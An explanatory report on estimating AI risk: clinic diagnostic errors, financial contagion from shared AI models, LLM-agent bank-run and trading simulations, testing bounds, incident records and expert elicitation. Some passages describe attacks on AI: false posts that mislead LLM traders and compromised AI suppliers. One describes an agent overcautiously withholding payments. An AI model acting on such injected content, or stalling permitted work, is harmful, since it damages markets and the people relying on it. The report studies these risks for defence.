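The clinic must first assume that its melanomas and photographs resemble those in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. This means at most one miss in a million for people in the expected operating environment, but the miss rate could be higher in a different one. A clinic with older cameras or more patients with unusual melanomas could have far more than 10% of its melanomas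 mislabelled.

It then needs two figures for how doctors respond: how often they accept a wrong "harmless" label and how often they overrule a correct warning. A single figure for how often they follow the AI's advice would hide the difference. The test result is the same in every row of this table, with 20 wrong labels and 180 correct warnings a year:

| How doctors use the AI | Wrong "harmless" labels accepted | Correct warnings overruled | Melanoma patients sent home per year |
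|---|---|---|---|
| They rely on it heavily | 80% | 1% | 17.8 |
| They see the label, then examine the mole | 50% | 2% | 13.6 |
| They distrust it | 20% | 10% | 22.0 |
| They examine the mole, then see the label | 25% | 2% | 8.6 |

Distrustful doctors catch most of the AI's mistakes but send home the most patients, because they also overrule 18 correct warnings. Showing the label only after the examination would reduce the total from 13.6 to 8.6, while halving the AI's miss rate without changing the order would reduce it to 8.8.

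The response rates also depend on conditions. A trainee at the end of a long day may accept more of the AI's labels than a specialist in the morning. The clinic should state its assumption in a testable form: during normal working hours, specialists who see the AI's label first accept it for 50 of every 100 melanomas that this version labels harmless. It can then measure the figure by showing the specialists melanomas that the AI actually mislabelled, in an exercise under the same conditions.

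SaferAI uses a different method to estimate a parameter from test results. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate the parameter's value for someone using that model. The method assumes that a model that can solve a difficult task can also solve all the easier ones. However, Wisakanto and colleagues describe AI abilities as uneven, with impressive performance in some areas and serious gaps in others.

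An operator should be wary of assuming that a more capable model causes either more or less harm. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* found that harm so far correlates only weakly with capability, because many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems.

### Running the model and reporting the result

The clinic doesn't know that doctors accept exactly half of the wrong labels. Suppose it thinks the true rate is 50% with a probability of one half, and 30% or 70% with a probability of one quarter each. If everything else is known, the model gives:

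| Wrong labels accepted | Probability | Melanoma patients sent home per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 13.6 |
| 70% | 25% | 17.6 |

The average is 13.6, and there is a 75% chance that the AI is worse than the baseline of 12. The table also shows that a better measurement of the acceptance rate could change the decision. A full simulation makes the same calculation while varying all the uncertain parameters at once, including the baseline.

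This distribution describes uncertainty about the long-run average, not chance variation from year to year. Even if the average were exactly 13.6 and the cases were independent, the yearly number would fall between about 7 and 20 in 19 years out of 20. A first year with only ten such patients would therefore be weak evidence that the AI had improved on the baseline. Murray and colleagues' simulation also covers only uncertainty about averages. They warn that it probably understates the total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling those events separately.

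### The systems-safety objection

Many safety engineers doubt that such calculations capture how accidents happen. Leveson sees accidents as the result of inadequate control. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) says this makes safety "a control problem rather than a component reliability problem". On this view, accidents should not be modelled as chains of failures, because parts that all work correctly can still interact unsafely. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives this reason for using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on a robot that assists with breast scans. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl.

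The skin clinic could have such an accident. Suppose it can remove moles from 20 patients a week and doctors normally refer 18. The AI correctly spots more moles that deserve testing, and referrals rise to 25. The queue grows by five patients a week, so after 20 weeks it holds 100 patients and a new patient waits five weeks. The booking desk schedules patients in order of arrival, as its rules require, and some melanomas spread while patients wait. No part of the system has failed, and the fault tree above would miss the harm because it counts only patients whom a doctor sends home.

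Improving one part can make the whole system worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found this in a simulated financial market where the models behaved alike.

The objection is a good reason not to start with a fault tree, but it doesn't rule out a quantitative estimate. An analyst who maps the control loops first will include the booking desk and notice that nobody adjusts its capacity when referrals rise. The queue can then be added to the quantitative model. If a five-week wait harms 2% of the roughly 186 melanoma patients whom doctors refer each year, it adds almost four harmed patients a year to the estimate. Researchers have combined the two approaches. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) cites work that joins STPA to Bayesian networks for a ship's fire-fighting system, and to fault trees for a group of mobile robots. The existence of these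 combinations doesn't show that their predictions are accurate.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that engineers can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power network, and that the model may find new ways to fail. An operator can instead treat the whole model as one component and measure how it behaves in each scenario, but it can't do this for scenarios that nobody has imagined. Bayesian networks can include a "leak", the probability that the harm occurs for a reason not in the diagram, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity. An operator that did the same would be assuming that its list of causes was complete.

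Some interactions will remain too poorly understood to be given a useful probability. The clinic could set fixed limits for these, such as pausing the AI whenever patients with a suspicious mole wait more than two weeks. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, similarly combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest.

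## What have researchers found by tracing AI failures through the financial system?

A paper submitted in August 2026 combines STPA, tests of language models and a model of contagion between banks in a case study of the UK's Real Time Gross Settlement system. Such systems settle large payments between banks one by one, and a payment goes through only if the sending bank has enough money in its account.

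Banks that use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones depend on each other's timing. Suppose bank A owes bank B €100 million, B owes C the same amount and C owes A the same amount, but only A has any money in its account. If A pays, B can pay C and C can pay A, so €100 million settles €300 million of debts. If an AI agent at A holds the money back as a precaution, none of the three payments goes through, even though the agent's caution might look sensible to anyone who examined only A.

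*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes tests of ChatGPT on simulated payment problems, such as choosing which payments to make first during a sudden shortage of money. Its answers were broadly consistent in simple cases but less so in complex ones. A bank could learn something about its own agent from such tests, but not what would happen if several banks' agents waited for one another to pay.

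To answer that, an analyst has to model how a problem spreads. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2026) argues that a list of possible triggers isn't an analysis of systemic risk, the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working properly.

### How a loss spreads from bank to bank

A contagion model starts with each bank's balance sheet, which lists what the bank owns and what it owes. The difference is the bank's capital, which is the loss it can absorb. The model also includes the loans between banks. (Finance researchers call these loans "exposures", which here doesn't mean the number of occasions for failure.) The analyst then applies a shock, such as a wave of bad loans, and sets a threshold for failure, usually the point where a bank's losses exceed its capital. Each failure causes losses for the banks that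 lent to the failed bank, so the analyst repeats the calculation until no more banks fail.

Here is an invented example with three banks, in which lenders lose 60% of what they lent to a bank that fails:

| Bank | Capital | Lent to another bank | Loss if that bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €8 billion | Nothing | None |
| B | €6 billion | €9 billion to A | €5.4 billion |
| C | €5 billion | €10 billion to B | €6 billion |

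Suppose an AI system at bank A approves thousands of bad loans and A loses €9 billion. The loss exceeds A's capital, so A fails. B loses €5.4 billion and survives with €0.6 billion of capital left. C loses nothing, because it lent only to B.

Now suppose all three banks use the same AI system, and the same fault also costs B and C €1 billion each. B's losses rise to €6.4 billion, so it fails too. C then loses €6 billion on its loan to B, on top of the €1 billion from the fault, and also fails. Three banks fail instead of one, even though the loans between them are the same as before. B fails because the fault costs it more than the €0.6 billion it has left. If the fault cost B only €0.5 billion, only A would fail.

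The result also depends heavily on the assumed 60%. Suppose A has €100 billion of assets and €92 billion of debts. After losing €9 billion, it has €91 billion left to repay them. If it could sell everything at full value, its lenders would lose only about 1% of their money. B would lose about €0.1 billion on its loan to A, so both B and C would survive even with the shared AI system. A cascade this large therefore requires A to sell its assets quickly at low prices, or to lose much of their value some other way.

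### Why a shared model changes the result

Sharing an AI model can increase the harm even if the firms have lent each other nothing. Take ten firms, each with a 1% chance of an AI failure in a given year, and assume that a fault in a shared model makes every firm that uses it fail. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail together. One failure then costs €10 million, while ten at once cost €1 billion, because customers can no longer switch temporarily to another firm.

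| Arrangement | Average number of failures per year | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all ten fail | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 0.1 | 9.6% | 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰ | €1.1 million |
| Two models, five firms each | 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.01% | €5.1 million |
| One shared model | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | €10 million |

The expected harm with one shared model is about nine times as high as with independent systems, even though, as with the insurer's 1,000 operators, the average number of failures is the same. The shared model would have to be about nine times as reliable to make up for this, which a large supplier with good testing might achieve.

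Even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that all ten firms fail together. If a tenth of each firm's 1% chance of failure comes from a fault at a common supplier, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1%.

Financial authorities see this kind of sharing as a risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The ESRB (2026), the European Union's board for risks to the whole financial system, also points to shared technology and widely used open-source components. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the processors for AI in data centres at about 92%. But market shares alone don't show how much would fail at once. A shortage of Nvidia's chips would mostly delay new purchases, whereas a faulty update to a shared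 model could affect every user within hours.

Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, treat a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other products are built) as a common exposure that remains however many agents a firm adds. They distinguish this from contagion, in which a fault spreads from one agent to the next. If each affected agent passes the fault to 0.5 others on average, one initial fault affects two agents in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). At 0.9 the total is ten, and above a threshold of one the fault can spread through much of the network.

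A bank can limit contagion by dividing its agents into separate groups, or by making them different enough that the same attack doesn't work on all of them. But according to Nagaraj and Lee, the minimum level of systemic risk falls only if the bank prevents the shared fault or removes the common dependency. They also model incidents that temporarily make further incidents more likely.

### A simulated attack on an AI supplier

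*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models both banks' reliance on shared AI suppliers and contagion between banks. Leytes, who works for the financial software company NICE Actimize, used entirely synthetic data to simulate 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks, with 2,476 links between suppliers and banks and 1,400 debts between banks. The largest supplier serves 194 of the banks.

The simulation starts with an attacker who has compromised a supplier, and then repeats four steps:

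1. Each compromised supplier can infect any other supplier that serves one of the same banks, with a probability of 10%. It recovers with a probability of 18%.
2. Banks that use a compromised supplier may become impaired, which means that they lose some of their ability to operate. This is more likely for banks that rely heavily on the supplier and on AI.
3. A bank whose impairment reaches a threshold causes losses for other banks in proportion to the debts between them.
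4. A bank fails when these losses exceed a set fraction of its capital.

| What the attacker compromises | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One highly critical supplier | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| One moderately critical supplier | 71 | $194 billion |
| One supplier of low criticality | 12 | Almost none |
| Two highly critical suppliers | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| One highly critical supplier that takes twice as long to fix the fault | 152 | $2,342 billion |

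In Leytes's simulation, an attack on one highly critical supplier led to an average of 8.1 bank failures, compared with 1.4 for a moderately critical one. Compromising ten suppliers of low criticality at the same time impaired only about 27 banks, and the average loss was close to zero. The concentration of customers mattered far more than the number of compromised suppliers.

These results follow from the simulation's rules, some of which are questionable, starting with how infections spread between suppliers. Each supplier shares at least one bank with about 41 others, so Leytes calculates that one infection would lead to about 0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 = 22.8 more. By the same formula, the infection probability would have to fall from 10% to below 0.44% per step for an attack to die out. In the simulation, an attack on a highly critical supplier spreads to 43 of the 60 suppliers at its peak. It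 isn't clear why sharing a customer would let a fault spread so easily from a fraud-screening service to a credit-scoring service.

The rule that turns operational trouble into losses for other banks is also doubtful. A bank with faulty fraud screening may lose money and customers, but it still owes its lenders the same amount and will usually repay them. The published algorithm has no step that lowers a bank's impairment, so in the model a bank continues to cause losses even after its supplier has fixed the fault. Leytes says the data don't represent any particular country or supplier and that none of the numbers are forecasts.

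Even a realistic version of the simulation would estimate only how severe a successful attack would be, not how likely one is, because every run begins after the attack has succeeded. For a highly critical supplier, the expected harm would be about $1.6 billion a year if the annual chance of a successful attack were one in 1,000, and about $16 billion if it were one in 100.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

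Ten banks that buy AI models from ten suppliers are safer than ten banks that share one supplier only if the suppliers' models go wrong in different ways. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, researchers at MIT and Harvard tested this with seven language models and 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, how much the price fluctuated and analysts' opinions.

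For each model, the researchers set aside the trading that the gap could explain, since buying an underpriced asset pushes its price in the right direction. They then compared the rest of the trading across models. For example, two models might both buy more than the gap justified whenever the price had recently risen. This remaining trading was more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on two general measures of capability. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

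The consequences follow from a formula for the average leftover action of *N* models:

variance = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρσ*²

Variance measures how widely a quantity varies. Here *σ*² is the variance for a single model and *ρ* is the average correlation between models, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they move together perfectly. Adding models shrinks the first part towards zero but doesn't change the second, which sets a floor on the variance. The researchers measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With ten models the variance falls to about 0.011, so adding more barely reduces it further. Ten independent models would reduce it to 0.002.

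The correlation was measured on real models, so it is better evidence than an assumed infection rate. However, the seven models form only 21 pairs, and these are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit from buying from different suppliers.

The researchers then tested three of the language models, one at a time, in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced random ones, the price followed the true value more closely. Similar behaviour helped here because the AI traders had accurate information.

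In another experiment, every AI trader read eight comments in each round claiming that the stated true value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Every AI trade moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's trades did, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

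The title's claim about better models combines two separate findings. In the trading scenarios, more capable models behaved more alike, and in the market, similar behaviour did damage when the shared information was false. The researchers didn't test whether upgrading the models in one market made it less stable. They also gave every AI trader the same false comments, so the errors were bound to coincide. A real market would have some traders who hadn't seen the comments or didn't believe them.

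*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how false information spreads inside a single trading system of several AI agents. The attacker can only write social media posts, which an analyst agent reads and a coordinating agent then uses to decide on trades. Some ways of connecting the agents and instructing the coordinator reduced the damage from the same number of posts, so a bank could lower its risk without changing the model.

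### Language models as depositors and lenders

A bank run can start without false information. A bank lends out most of its customers' money, so it can't repay everyone at once, and customers who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested whether language models would do the same. In their bank-run experiment, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays them from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. For example, if it sells assets for 85% of their later value, it gives up €1.18 million of that value to raise €1 million. Each withdrawal therefore leaves less for the depositors who stay. In a second experiment, eight lenders decide in turn whether to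 renew their loans to a company whose investments pay out later.

The researchers ran each experiment 35 times, five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 27 runs (77%) and the company in 29 (83%), although both would have survived if the depositors and lenders had stayed. In 26 of its 29 failures, the company failed before its first investments paid out. In a third experiment, investors funded a project and got their money back if it didn't launch. That project failed in only 23% of runs.

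No model was safe in every setting. With DeepSeek, the bank survived all five runs, but the company failed in all five. With Claude Sonnet, the bank never survived, but the company survived three of five runs. Testing a model in one financial role is therefore a poor guide to how groups of agents using it will behave in another.

Fu and colleagues then let the participants commit to staying, in three different ways:

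| Arrangement | Banks that survived, out of 35 | Companies that survived, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 8 | 6 |
| The bank or company pays those who commit | 19 | 18 |
| The bank or company asks for unpaid commitments | 25 | 22 |
| Depositors or lenders form their own coalition | 26 | 20 |

Paying for commitments helped less than the unpaid arrangements, partly because the promised payments added to what the bank or company owed. Committing early also seemed to help. When participants had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Results varied widely between models, though. With coalitions, five models saved the bank every time, but the two GPT models saved it only once in ten runs.

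Fu and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which uncoordinated decisions would probably lead to failure, because a bank that always survived would reveal little about how the models behave. The 77% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a real bank would fail. When they tested four of the models with easier settings, the bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs. The results for individual models are also uncertain because each model had only five runs. If a model's bank had a 45% chance of surviving each run, it would still fail in all five about 5% of the time.

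Withdrawals may also have been more common because each model reported a probability of withdrawing, which the software then used to draw its action at random. A depositor that reported 5% in each of 12 rounds would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once, even though it favored staying every time. An agent that always took the action it favored might never withdraw.

The experiments can't show whether AI adoption would make bank runs more likely, because they included no human depositors for comparison. They also can't show whether a mixture of models would be safer, because every participant in a given trial used the same model.

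### Two kinds of AI investor

Different types of AI can react differently to the same risk. In May 2026, the European Central Bank published simulations in which AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Some were language models, which decide based on the situation described in their prompt and patterns learned in training. Others used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a score for each action, raising it after a good result and lowering it after a bad one.

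When there was a risk of default, the Q-learning investors withdrew too often, even if the fund's investments were strong and staying would have been better for them. The explanation is the hot stove effect, named after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids even a cold stove. In an invented example, staying earns 5% in 19 rounds out of 20 and loses 50% in the other, for an average gain of 2.25%, while withdrawing always earns 1%. An investor whose score for staying has settled at 5 then suffers the loss. If it gives the newest result half the weight, the score falls to (5 − 50) ÷ 2 = −22.5. It now withdraws every time, so it never sees the good results that would correct the score.

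The ECB concludes that financial stability may depend as much on the type of AI as on economic conditions. If so, a bank or regulator would need to know which type of system investors use, as well as how many use AI. The simulation tests the two methods fairly under its own rules, but those rules include how quickly the Q-learning investors learn and how often they retry an action that went badly. In the example, an investor that occasionally tried staying again would eventually recover from its one bad experience. The researchers chose Q-learning partly because it is easy to interpret, and real trading systems may be more complex.

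### What real data could test

The experiments with language models measured how the models respond, but the researchers chose the market or bank in which those responses had consequences. In Leytes' simulation, both the behaviour and the surroundings are assumptions. Checking each study would require different data.

| Study | Measured on AI systems | Set by the researchers | Data that could test it |
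|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated market | Trades by language models | How trades move the price; who reads the false comments | Real orders around false news, labelled by the AI model behind them |
| Bank runs and loan renewals | Probabilities of withdrawing or demanding repayment | Cash, discounts and the use of one model per run | Withdrawals by customers' AI agents and by people at the same bank |
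| Fund investors | Withdrawals by two types of AI | Returns, default risk and learning rules | Fund withdrawals, labelled by the type of AI |
| Attack on a supplier | Nothing | Suppliers, banks, infection rates and losses | Supplier contracts, outage logs and debts between banks |

Analysts could first check contagion models against past crises. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* uses the run on Silicon Valley Bank and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world, as benchmarks for its scenarios. An analyst could enter the list of banks that used CrowdStrike into a contagion model and predict which services would stop, for how long, and whether other banks would lose money. If the model predicted a wave of bank failures, which didn't happen, its link between operational trouble and financial losses would need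 correcting. This would test the part of the pathway that Leytes had to assume, though not how AI behaves.

Supervisors could also measure, before a crisis, how similarly banks' AI systems react. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical study, proposes stress tests that expose AI systems to the same extreme signal, measure how similar the systems are and include the knock-on effects of their reactions. It presents the proposal as conditional on its model's assumptions, but the test would replace one of the most important, the correlation between banks' mistakes, with a measurement. No bank could run the test alone, because it would need access to its competitors' systems.

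## Where do the probabilities come from, and how far can they be trusted?

The correlation between banks' mistakes is one of many numbers that an analyst would like to measure but often has to assume. Evidence for the numbers in a pathway can come from five kinds of source:

| Source | What it can inform | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | How often the AI fails on a given kind of case | Test cases differ from real ones |
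| Incident records | Which pathways to harm exist, and how severe the harm can be | Newsworthy cases crowd out ordinary ones |
| Experiments with human reviewers | How many failures people catch | Participants are fresh and know that someone is watching |
| Expert estimates | Any factor without data, such as the number of attacks | Experts are overconfident and influence one another |
| Trials in operation | All factors, for common events | Trials are too short to include rare events |

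According to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, nobody has yet found a principled way to combine tests, incident records and expert judgement. An operator can at least pick the best source for each link in the pathway and note whether its bias is likely to make the result too high or too low.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the supplier of the control-room assistant releases a new version that makes no unsafe recommendations in 10,000 tests. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails once in 20,000 uses would pass all 10,000 tests about 61% of the time.

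The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If each test has the same probability *p* of a failure and the tests are independent, the probability that all *n* tests are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

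*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system passes all *n* of its tests, statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because at any higher rate the chance of at least one failure would have been more than 95%. The true rate may be far lower.

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, or about six unsafe recommendations a year among the control room's 20,000. Expected harm is therefore at most £18,000 a year with staff review, under which 2% of unsafe recommendations cause harm, and at most £180,000 with automatic execution. The supplier would need 60,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to one unsafe recommendation a year. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the bound from about six a year to more than nine.

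The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the real work. If the supplier made the 10,000 cases by slightly varying 100 situations, the model may pass or fail all the variants of a situation together. The evidence is then closer to 100 tests than to 10,000, and the bound rises to 3%, or 600 unsafe recommendations a year. Tests made up only of ordinary days also provide little evidence of how the model performs on stormy days.

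Very low failure rates require an impractical amount of testing to confirm. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

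Butler and Finelli also rejected estimating how often separately written programs fail together by multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes that the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and an accident requires both to fail at once, multiplying the rates gives one in ten billion. Engineers could confirm independence only by observing how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as testing for the very low rate directly.

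The same limit applies to people and old equipment. The water company would need 3,000 years without a town-wide loss of water to support its baseline figure of 0.001 a year from experience alone.

### What incident records leave out

Incident records contain the severe events that tests can't produce. CSET examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six mechanisms by which AI causes harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200. In three of them, someone intends the harm and designs a system to do damage, misuses an ordinary system or attacks one. The other three are unintentional and occur when the AI fails, when the people who oversee it fail, or when a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its surroundings.

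An operator can use these six mechanisms as a checklist for missing pathways. The water company's estimate, for instance, might include wrong pump settings but not an attack on the AI or a schedule that works as designed and wears out the pipes.

The records can't show how common each mechanism is because, as with the 203 financial incidents, nobody counts the uses that went well. CSET notes that the database gained 279 incidents between the start of 2025 and its report that October, and suggests that efforts to prevent harm may be falling short. That may be true, but if uses tripled while incidents doubled, the rate of incidents per use fell by a third.

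The database also depends on journalists, so it over-represents cases that attract attention. Suppose AI systems at water companies cause 1,000 wrong bills and two deaths in a year. If the press reports both deaths but only one wrong bill in 500, the database will contain two of each. An analyst who assumed the database was representative would conclude that half of all harmful events are deaths.

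Companies' own reports do little to fill the gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. They could compare 1,901 of these with the risk warnings that a company involved had filed with the SEC before and after the incident. The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In half of the cases, the filings never mentioned that type of risk. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. These omissions are understandable, since companies write the filings for investors, but they mean that a filing without a warning is poor evidence of a safe product.

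Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. The sample includes only companies that file with the SEC, so the share would be different for all 9,001. A water company that used these incidents to estimate its own risks would still learn mostly about online platforms and cars. Its own logs are a better source for failure rates because they also record days when nothing went wrong.

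### How often people catch wrong advice

Experiments can show what people do when the AI is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

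In 48 decisions, a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 64.6%. For a pathway, though, the analyst also needs the decisions in which both were wrong from the start. These can be worked out from the published counts:

| When the AI was wrong | Decisions | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Doctor wrong at first | 44 | 0 |
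| **All** | **92** | **31 (34%)** |

About two thirds of the AI's wrong answers ended in a wrong decision. An analyst who assumed that doctors catch 65% of the AI's mistakes would underestimate the number of wrong decisions by almost half. But 44 of the 61 wrong decisions would have been wrong without the AI, so they also belong in the baseline.

Doctors kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (34.8%) when they thought at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they thought none did. Citations normally help readers check an answer, but here their apparent support for the AI was associated with doctors giving up correct answers. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the experiment can't prove that they caused this. Questions with misleading sources may have been harder. The sample is also small, so the 95%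 confidence interval for the overall rate of 64.6% runs from 51% to 78%.

Specialists who work with images show a similar pattern. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 were changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, so most of the matches need not reflect blind trust. As with the skin clinic's unusual melanomas, the cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

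### From a trial to routine work

Sixteen questions are too few to show what happens to reviewers after a year. People may check less once they have seen hundreds of good recommendations, or start to ignore a tool that warns too often. They may also learn when to trust a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

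They define four effects that a trial could measure. Suppose that control-room staff at first let 2% of unsafe recommendations become harmful events, as before, but that after a year of routine the figure is 5%:

| Effect | Comparison | Change in expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the assistant, compared with no assistant | −£100,000 |
| Habituation | Use after a year, compared with first use | +£450,000 |
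| Global | Use after a year, compared with no assistant | +£350,000 |
| Skilling | Work without the assistant after a year's use, compared with never having had it | +£60,000 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A short trial would measure something close to the immediate effect, so its results would favour adoption even though the assistant would do more harm than good within a year. The skilling effect, an invented £60,000 in this example, reflects the skill staff have lost by the time someone switches the assistant off.

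To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose dividing staff into four groups. One has the tool throughout the trial, one never has it, one receives it at staggered times, and one loses it at staggered times. Comparing staff who have the tool with staff who don't needs fewer people, but it yields only the global effect. Switching the tool on and off at random from case to case can bias the result, because advice on one case may affect a later unaided decision. Their method assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, which an operator would have to arrange with the supplier.

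CSET describes a case in which routine review failed. A language-testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests and marked all the others as questionable. The UK government cancelled visas as a result. If each reviewer misses 20% of wrong flags, the two together miss only 4% provided that their errors are independent. Their errors are not independent if both reviewers start from the same flag and trust the software that raised it.

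An operator can avoid some of these problems by measuring the AI in its own operations. It can start by recording the AI's recommendations without showing them to staff. At about 55 a day, the control room would collect 10,000 in six months. At the original version's failure rate of 0.5%, about 50 of these would be unsafe, which is enough to estimate the rate reasonably well. The operator could then run a live trial to measure how often staff accept bad advice.

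Harmful events are too rare to estimate reliably from a short trial. If they happen twice a year on average, a six-month trial has a 37% chance of containing none. Estimates of severity will usually have to come from past accidents or from experts.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Some quantities can't be estimated from records, such as how many criminals would attack a company through its new AI system. Structured expert elicitation obtains estimates from people while limiting the influence of overconfidence and the most vocal participants. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts study the evidence and give private estimates, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates privately. Analysts combine the revised estimates.

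Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for SaferAI's study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. The scenario involved a criminal group that extorts money from small and medium-sized businesses by locking their data. Each expert estimated ten factors for AI systems at each of five levels of ability, making 50 estimates per expert. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After an online discussion, they made all the estimates again.

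The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some were much better than others at allowing for the chance that they were wrong. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked that value.

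An earlier pilot shows how experts can look at the same test result and draw different conclusions. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malicious software with an AI's help. The starting figure without AI was 25%. The experts had to imagine an AI that could solve a security puzzle that took the fastest human team about four hours. After discussion, three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while two in another settled on 33%. (The analysis excluded two further experts who had misread the question.)

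The higher group thought that criminals with limited skills would benefit greatly. The lower group replied that real attacks are messier than puzzles. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement, but an experiment might, if it had people attempt realistic attacks with and without AI. The discussions also brought the estimates closer together, since one member of the higher group had moved from 40% to 55%. Agreement among experts who have just talked to one another is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

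To combine the estimates in the larger study, SaferAI fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities, it used one whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose a shift leader thinks that two harmful events a year are most likely, with one as the minimum and nine as the maximum. The weighted average is (1 + 4 × 2 + 9) ÷ 6 = 3 events, or £450,000 a year, which is above the £400,000 baseline. Using only the most likely number would give £300,000, which is below it.

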